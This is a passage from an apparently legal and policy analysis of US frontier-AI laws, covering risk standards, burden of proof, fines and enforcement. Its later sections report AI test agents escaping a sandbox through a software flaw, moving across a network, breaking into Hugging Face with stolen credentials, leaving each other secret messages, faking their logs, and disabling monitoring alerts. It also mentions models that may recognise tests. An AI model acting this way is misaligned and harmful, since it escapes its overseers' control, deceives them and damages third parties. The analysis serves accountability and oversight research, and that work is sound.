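The bill's definition is wider than the word suggests because it includes an "impending" catastrophic risk, which is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be close, but not the deaths. If releasing the biological model next week would create a foreseeable and material risk, that risk would count as impending even if an attack would take a year to prepare. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office repeats the definition without narrowing it.

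A judge might still read "imminent" more narrowly. Section 8 is about emergencies, and if every foreseeable risk counted as imminent, the word would add almost nothing. Bullock notes that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. A cautious Secretary might therefore wait for evidence of an actual plot, which would usually appear only after release. Congress could settle the question by stating that an order may rest on what a model would make possible once released.

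The Secretary would also have to know about the model in time. Developers can publish their transparency reports on the day of release, and they don't have to wait for a verifier's report before releasing a model. A verifier with good access might notice the danger earlier, but only the largest developers are required to have one. Mandatory testing like that in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government better information before release, though the bill doesn't give the government power to act on that information.

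The AI Kill Switch Act would be weaker at this stage because it covers systems that developers offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that break-in, because the agent was using an unreleased model and the break-in began during a test.

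An emergency order, like a European recall, is less effective once a developer has published a model's weights. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off only because customers used it through the company's own service. An order under section 8 would cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. It would not bind an unconnected person who had downloaded the weights and was working alone.

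An order could still stop the developer from hosting the model or publishing an improved version. To prevent the copies from spreading, the Secretary would have to act before publication, when the evidence is likely to be weakest. The power to restrict particular means of access would help, because the Secretary could forbid publication of the weights but let customers keep using the model through the developer's service, where the developer could still watch for misuse and shut it down.

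## What "unreasonable risk" means and who must prove it

A judge hearing a case under a release ban, or a private verifier checking a developer's safeguards, has to decide how much risk is too much. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act gave judges only the words "unreasonable risk". Congress had used the same words in a 1976 chemical law, and regulators found them hard to apply. A court could borrow a meaning from negligence law, or a legislature could write a clearer test that either compares a model's benefits with its risks or sets a fixed limit.

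### The test from negligence law

The best-known account of reasonable care in American law comes from a shipping case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, hit a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities:

- B, the burden of adequate precautions, such as the cost of keeping someone on board;
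- P, the probability that the barge would break away;
- L, the loss if it did.

The owner was negligent if the precaution cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent (B < P × L). If a precaution would remove only half of the risk, a court should compare the cost with half of the expected harm.

For an AI model, B includes engineers' time, lost sales and the inconvenience to honest users. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's biological filters block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and that some competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. A developer can estimate B fairly well. It can also describe a plausible catastrophe and put a rough figure on L, but its probability is much harder to estimate.

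The following figures are illustrative. Releasing a model might lead to an engineered epidemic that does $100 billion of harm, equivalent to 10,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. Experts put the probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. The developer could remove the risk by delaying release to rebuild its filter, at a cost of $10 million.

| Probability of the epidemic | Expected harm (P × L) | Is it negligent to skip the $10 million delay? |
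|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 | No, the delay costs 100 times the expected harm |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | The two sides are equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Yes, the delay costs a tenth of the expected harm |

A court would find the release reasonable if it accepted the low estimate and negligent if it accepted the high one.

A judge could also average the estimates, weighting each by its chance of being right. If the chances are even, the expected harm is about $50 million, nearly all of it from the high estimate. Even if the high estimate has only one chance in ten of being right, the expected harm is slightly above $10 million and the delay is still worth its cost. A pessimistic expert can therefore strongly influence a judge who averages. But courts more often choose the more convincing expert, and they would then reject a high estimate that had one chance in ten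 of being right.

The Hand formula is flexible because the precautions it requires change with the technology. It is also unpredictable for developers, who have to guess before release which expert a judge will believe years later.

### Benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses a different test. A developer's safeguards would be acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill would have licensed verifiers apply this test, but failing it would not automatically make a release unlawful.

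If the model in the example has expected benefits of $2 billion, it passes the benefit test without the developer spending $10 million on the delay, even on the high estimate of $100 million in expected harm. Under the Hand formula, a judge who accepted that estimate would find the developer negligent. The benefit test is therefore lenient towards valuable models, because large benefits can excuse a developer that skips a cheap precaution.

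The test is stricter for a model of little value. If its expected benefits were only $50 million, the model would fail under the high estimate even if no filter could make it safer. A court could reach the same result with the Hand formula by treating the decision not to release it as a precaution that costs $50 million in lost benefits.

A verifier would need evidence about benefits as well as risks, but the bill does not specify whether a company's profits count, how to compare a faster cure with a possible epidemic, or whether to count benefits that a rival's model already provides. Developers know the most about how their products are used, but they also have a strong incentive to be optimistic about the benefits. The bill counts only catastrophic risks, so it would usually leave out a likely accident that would kill 40 people.

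How well a developer could predict the decision would depend on the verifier. Each applicant for a verifier's licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find them adequate. A developer could learn those methods in advance, which a defendant in a negligence case cannot do. But another verifier might judge the same model differently, and a verifier whose methods became obsolete would lose its licence.

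### A fixed limit

A law could instead set a numerical limit. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers can support such estimates with long records of how parts fail. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. A legal limit of one in ten thousand would be clear, but in the example it would fall within the range of the experts' estimates, so the court would still have to choose between the experts.

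A limit on what a model or its safeguards can do is easier to test. If the law allowed release only when testers defeat a filter in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, about 3,000 attempts without a success would give 95% confidence that the filter met the limit. A developer could run that test before release to check whether it complied. The result would hold only for attacks similar to those tested, so a new method published the next week could invalidate it.

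Even a numerical limit on capability can lead to a dispute. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as two years of progress in one. The company plans to strengthen its protection against theft and monitor its AI development more closely by the time it reaches that threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models as of mid-July and concluded that it had not reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident" in that assessment.

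Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold of two. Their best estimate for October was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

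Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on its wording. According to Rodriguez, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own AI. If only that part counts, a doubling in speed falls a little short of the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and thought the threshold had apparently been crossed. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report, whereas a limit in a statute would stay the same until legislators changed it.

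| Test | Evidence it needs | How predictable it is for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | Probability and size of the harm, and the cost and effect of each precaution | Low, until courts have decided several cases |
| FRONTIER Act's benefit test | Probability and size of both catastrophic harms and benefits | Moderate, if the verifier's methods are known in advance |
| Fixed probability | A numerical risk estimate that a court will trust | Clear limit, uncertain result |
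| Fixed capability | A repeatable test of the model or its safeguards | High if the test is simple and still works on new models |

### How good the evidence is

One of the most careful studies of biological misuse, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters switched off.

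For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. More of the AI group also reached almost every intermediate step.

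So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a further analysis, not planned in advance, that combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

A court would still have to turn this figure into a probability of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of someone causing the $100 billion epidemic without AI is one in ten thousand, and that AI changes this chance by the same proportion as it changed success in the laboratory. The central estimate then adds $4 million of expected harm, while the top of the range adds about $16 million and the bottom subtracts $2.6 million. The $10 million delay is too expensive on the central estimate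 but worthwhile at the top of the range, so even a large, well-designed trial would not settle the case. A real attacker might also have more skill, time or help than these volunteers, most of whom were undergraduates.

The models in the trial are also now more than a year old. Amodei says Anthropic has since "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. He gave no figures in the reply, so outsiders cannot compare those trials with this one.

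Evidence is less direct for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's August report presents something close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It claims that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four separate arguments support this claim, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

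Combining four moderate arguments into a stronger one is reasonable if they do not share a flaw. But a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could undermine more than one of the arguments. Anthropic says one limitation of the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The verbal ratings would also be hard to use in court. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" in February 2026 and raised it to "low" in August, after its models had attacked other organisations' systems during tests. A judge cannot multiply "low" by $100 billion, because one reader may take the word to mean a chance of one in a hundred and another one in a million.

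METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) supports both sides of such an argument. METR agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

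The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. An assurance based on limited capabilities will not last long if models keep improving, and developers may not notice when it stops being true. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests of research tasks have become too easy to distinguish between its models. The same blog reports that a gap in the company's chemical and biological filters went unnoticed for eleven months, so an estimate made during that time would have assumed protection that was partly missing.

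Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's own warning that safety test results can also change when testers use open questions instead of multiple choice. In a lawsuit, each side could therefore commission a respectable test that favoured it.

Experts do not agree on the larger dangers either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Most people in the field thought such risks were more likely a few years away. A court could hear either view from a qualified witness.

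### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

The burden of proof decides who loses an uncertain case. In most American civil cases, the party that sues must show that its claim is more likely true than not. Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, the attorney general would therefore normally have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable. The FRONTIER Act would also require the Commerce Secretary to support an emergency order with evidence. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, signatories must justify to the AI Office why their models' risks are acceptable.

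In the $100 billion example, the state's expert might testify that the probability is one in a thousand and the developer's expert that it is one in a million. If the judge finds them equally convincing, neither side has proved whether the probability is above one in ten thousand, the level above which the delay is worth its cost. Whichever side has the burden of proof therefore loses. The model stays on sale if the state must show danger, and the developer has to delay the release if it must show safety.

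The October review of Anthropic's report could also have helped either side, depending on who had the burden of proof. An attorney general trying to prove that the company's models were dangerous would have got little help from it, because the reviewers thought the risk was low. But if Anthropic had been required to prove that its models were safe, its opponents could have cited the reviewers' finding that the report was inadequate. The company might then have had to withdraw models that the reviewers believed were probably safe.

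A burden of proof on the state is hard to meet because the developer holds most of the evidence. METR could examine Anthropic's research data only because the company invited it to, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but the attorney general needs some reason to sue first. Judges can also exclude expert opinions based on unreliable methods. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and a developer's lawyers would surely make the same criticism of the state's forecast.

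Putting the burden of proof on the developer creates a different problem. Testers can show that a filter resisted 3,000 attacks, but they can't practically run enough tests to show that the chance of an epidemic is below one in a million. A law that demanded such proof could keep almost every advanced model off the market, including ones that would speed up medical research. Small developers would also find it harder than large ones to pay for the evidence.

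The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that delaying a safe model is easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one. A company can release a delayed model next month, but nobody can undo an epidemic or recall weights that strangers have already copied. This justifies a short delay when the possible harm is enormous, but not an indefinite wait for proof that science cannot provide.

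A legislature could divide the burden of proof. The state would first have to show that a model had a dangerous ability, such as guiding novices through the laboratory steps where they usually fail. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards kept people from using that ability. This seems fairer than putting the whole burden on either side, because an outside tester with access to the model can measure the ability, and the developer knows its own safeguards best. The state would still need that access, and the law would have to set a standard for the safeguards.

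### Whether a reporting duty avoids the problem

Supporters of reporting duties can reply that a law like SB 53 needs no agreed threshold. This is true for permission to release, since the developer in the example could publish both estimates and release the model without a court having to choose between them.

Skipping the $10 million delay makes sense for society only if the probability is below one in ten thousand. It may make sense for the developer at a much higher probability, because the developer receives the revenue and other people would suffer most of the harm. Yet under a reporting duty, the developer, which gains most from a release, decides how much risk is acceptable, unless its own framework prevents the release.

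A court may also have to rule on a threshold when the state enforces a developer's own framework. If the developer had promised certain safeguards once AI doubled the speed of research, the court might have to decide whether the speed had doubled, and an estimated speedup of between 1.3 and 3 times would not settle that. The case would still be narrower than one about unreasonable risk, because the court would not have to decide whether doubling was a sensible limit.

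False statements would be easier to judge. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If an attorney general challenged such a statement under SB 53, the judge could compare it with the company's internal data without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect most honest disagreements about uncertain evidence.

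A reporting duty is less useful if the report leaves out what readers need to judge the risk themselves. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's work, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own research. His reasons are understandable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. Anyone who read only Anthropic's report would have seen just the rating and the company's argument for it.

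SB 53 does not require a developer to give a numerical risk estimate. A legislature could require a numerical range and the assumptions that affect it most, without setting a limit on release. The range might be as wide as the one in the example, but readers could see whether the developer had relied on the low end when it decided to release the model.

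## Detection, penalties and the first disputes

A case can reach court only after someone notices that a developer may have broken the law. Some breaches are visible to anyone online, while others show up only in the developer's own records. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and two events have since tested it publicly: OpenAI's release of a coding model in February and a cyberattack by the company's AI agents in July. Neither appears to have led to a fine under the law.

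### How a breach comes to light

A missing transparency report is easy to notice. The developer has to publish the report by the day of release, so a journalist who sees a new model on sale can look for the report on the company's website. The journalist may not know whether the law applies, since developers often keep secret how much computing they used, but the attorney general could find out with a subpoena.

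Documents that go only to the state are harder to check. California's Office of Emergency Services knows which incident reports it has received, but when a company sends none, the office does not know whether the company had no incidents or hid them. In August 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

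Outsiders can catch some false reports by testing the model. If a developer reports that its filter blocks almost every request for help with a biological weapon, a researcher with an ordinary account can check by sending a few hundred requests. But only the developer has the data from its trial with volunteers. If it changed the figures, outsiders would find out only if an employee told them or someone inspected the records, as METR did at Anthropic.

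SB 53's own whistleblower protection would not cover an engineer who saw the altered figures but did not work on risk. That engineer would have to rely on California's general law protecting workers who report illegal conduct.

Readers can sometimes spot a broken promise by comparing a developer's framework, which describes what it will do, with its transparency report, which describes what it did. A mismatch seldom proves a breach, because a safeguard missing from the report may still exist inside the company. To prove one, the attorney general would need test logs and records of the decision to release the model. In Illinois, an auditor will review such records every year starting in 2028, without the need for a lawsuit.

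SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of an unreasonably risky model. Outsiders can see that a model has been released, but not how it behaves without its filters or which warnings the managers received. Even with every internal record, the attorney general would still have to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable. By contrast, a dated copy of the developer's website might be enough to prove that a report was missing.

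### Fines and orders to stop

A fine penalizes a developer for something it has already done. An injunction is a court order to stop or to fix the problem, and a developer that disobeys it is in contempt of court. A developer could receive an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act without having broken any rule.

| Law or bill | Largest fine | Can the state stop a model because of its risk? |
|---|---|---|
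| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% for later violations; only if the violation caused harm or was an imminent threat | Yes, through a court injunction |
| First RAISE Act (replaced) | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Yes, through a court injunction |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| Amended RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement | No |
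| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order (proposed) | None in the order itself | Yes, for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days |

SB 1047's maximum fine would have risen with the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the limit would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

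SB 53's maximum fine is small relative to the revenue of the companies it covers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the largest fine for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of revenue. The first RAISE Act's $30 million limit would have equalled just under four hours. Seven maximum fines under SB 53 would total less than an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

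An injunction could cost a developer much more than a fine. If a court stopped all of Anthropic's sales for a day, the company would lose about $185 million in revenue. An order against one model would cost less but, unlike a fine, would keep the model away from customers.

SB 53 does not provide for injunctions, but the attorney general could probably seek one under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it treats a violation of another statute, such as SB 53, as an unlawful practice. If a developer failed to publish a required report, the judge would presumably order it to do so. If a developer released a model in breach of its own framework, the attorney general could ask the judge to suspend the model until the developer complied.

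### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as the first model with "High" cybersecurity ability under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets.

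The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests, which involved hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing these tests necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model was High. It had no definitive proof but could not rule it out, so as a precaution it treated the model as High.

OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without the required safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which is a violation of SB 53.

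OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It had said in the system card that the extra safeguards were needed only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests while it developed better ones.

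The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Calvin, who had become general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was calling them ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it.

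The criticism about timing is persuasive because OpenAI published its explanation in the model's own safety report, so outsiders had no chance to object before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework and publish the change within 30 days, but OpenAI said its statement explained the existing wording, so a court would have had to decide what that wording meant. The law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would not have settled this, because it covers what a developer says about its risks and its compliance, not whether it follows its framework.

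If the court had accepted OpenAI's reading, it would next have had to decide how autonomous the model was, whereas under the Midas Project's reading the main question would have been which safeguards OpenAI had in place. Two public documents were enough to start the dispute within days of the release, but answering either question would have required evidence from inside the company.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public penalty or lawsuit over the release appears to have followed. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, and no court has ruled on whether it did.

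### Frameworks that promise little

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise only because OpenAI's framework contained a fairly specific one. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said SB 53 sets a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly".

His criticism applies especially to xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk that SpaceX has since acquired. In its August 2025 framework, xAI addressed the risk of losing control of a model partly with a test called MASK, which measures how often a model lies under pressure. xAI would accept a model for release if it lied in fewer than half of the cases.

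A developer can keep a promise like this, and so comply with SB 53, without making a dangerous model much safer. But because the promise is published, critics can see how lenient the limit is and compare it with what other developers promise.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software from public repositories.

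KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the service, gained wider access rights and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network until they reached one with an internet connection. According to OpenAI, they then inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. They broke into its servers, partly with stolen credentials.

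About 700 agents took part. METR and the research group Redwood Research later investigated and found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 had not required either company to say anything, so the public's knowledge of the attack depended on Hugging Face noticing it and OpenAI choosing to explain it.

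OpenAI also limited outside investigators to examining 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem, which are the questions a regulator would most want answered.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

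At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. For most kinds of critical safety incident, he was clearly right. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The attack also fell far short of the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that would have made it a catastrophe.

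Deception is less clear, because a developer may have to report it even if nobody is hurt. Agents that faked their logs may well have deceived OpenAI.

SB 53's exclusion covers only deception during a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The case would then have depended on whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A group of agents that could escape, coordinate and attack another company might meet that standard, but SB 53 does not specify how large the increase must be.

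METR and Redwood Research published their report in late August, after Snow spoke. The office has not publicly adopted a broader reading. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

A later discovery may fit the definition better. OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reports. As far as the report indicates, this did not happen in a test designed to provoke deception. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so it is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the state about it under that law.

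### California's lawsuit

Several states began asking questions soon after the attack. In a joint letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and others complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation the same month. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

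California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

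That figure was higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The investigation therefore produced evidence that neither SB 53 nor the company's own publications had provided, but little else. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

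OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports. He added that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins, but their disclosures do not refute the allegation that OpenAI's own monitoring was poor.

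#### The claims

In the lawsuit, the state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing models in this way.

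The complaint's caption cites only the statutes on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a supporting role, since a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on violations of other statutes. Some of the allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. The state says that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards and failed to comply with "its own internal policies". To use the second allegation under SB 53, Bonta would have to show that those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

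The older laws have practical advantages for the state because they do not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident and they let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Bonta is also seeking the profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

The total depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, much less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. But courts can count a misleading statement as a separate violation for each person who received it. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on more than 200,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a similar law on advertising.

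Private groups are suing under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations, including Public Citizen, ask a court to act against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

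No court has yet ruled on the state's claims. A victory for Bonta would show that California can act against unsafe testing without a release ban, but a defeat would reveal little about SB 53 unless the judge ruled on that law.

### Whether SB 1047 would have helped

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right about reporting. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had died. This included incidents in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request.

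Such a report would have added little for this attack, because OpenAI publicly disclosed its role within days of Hugging Face's announcement. It could have mattered more for the irregular activity in May and the other losses of control, if OpenAI had recognised them as incidents. The state might then have started asking questions before July.

The ban itself would probably not have prevented the attack. SB 1047 restricted internal use of dangerous models but exempted evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The required shutdown capability would also have helped little, because a company has to notice an attack before it can shut it down.

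The bill's requirements for cybersecurity before training and yearly outside audits from 2026 might have helped. Calvin thinks mandatory audits and a duty to take further precautions could have begun to address such incidents. An auditor might have noticed the weak monitoring. But the first audit might not have been finished by July, and nobody can know whether it would have found a flaw that OpenAI had missed.

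OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would fit that definition. Another attack described in the complaint, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company, would not fit because it involved no third party.

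## Challenges in court and federal preemption

So far, disputes over SB 53 have been about whether OpenAI complied with it. A developer could instead argue that the law is invalid because it violates the US Constitution or because a federal law overrides it. No court appears to have ruled on such a challenge to SB 53, the amended RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, or to a ban on releasing dangerous models. The closest guidance comes from cases about children's safety, social media and encryption.

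### When a required report violates free speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. A law that makes a company publish a report can therefore violate it, even if the company may do as it likes with its product. Courts use one of three tests:

- If the report contains purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information, such as a lawyer's fees, the state needs only a reasonable justification.
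- For other commercial speech, the state must show that the law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.
- For most other compelled speech, courts apply strict scrutiny. The state must have a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it, and few laws pass.

Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, show how much the outcome depends on which legal test the court applies. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California children's privacy law that required online businesses to write a report on every service children were likely to use. The report had to cover questions such as whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. Businesses also had to plan how to reduce the risks before any child used the service.

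The state argued that the reports were confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment can apply even to reports that only the government sees. Businesses could not write the reports without giving opinions on which content harms children, and the required plans turned businesses into censors for the state. The court applied strict scrutiny and kept the requirement blocked.

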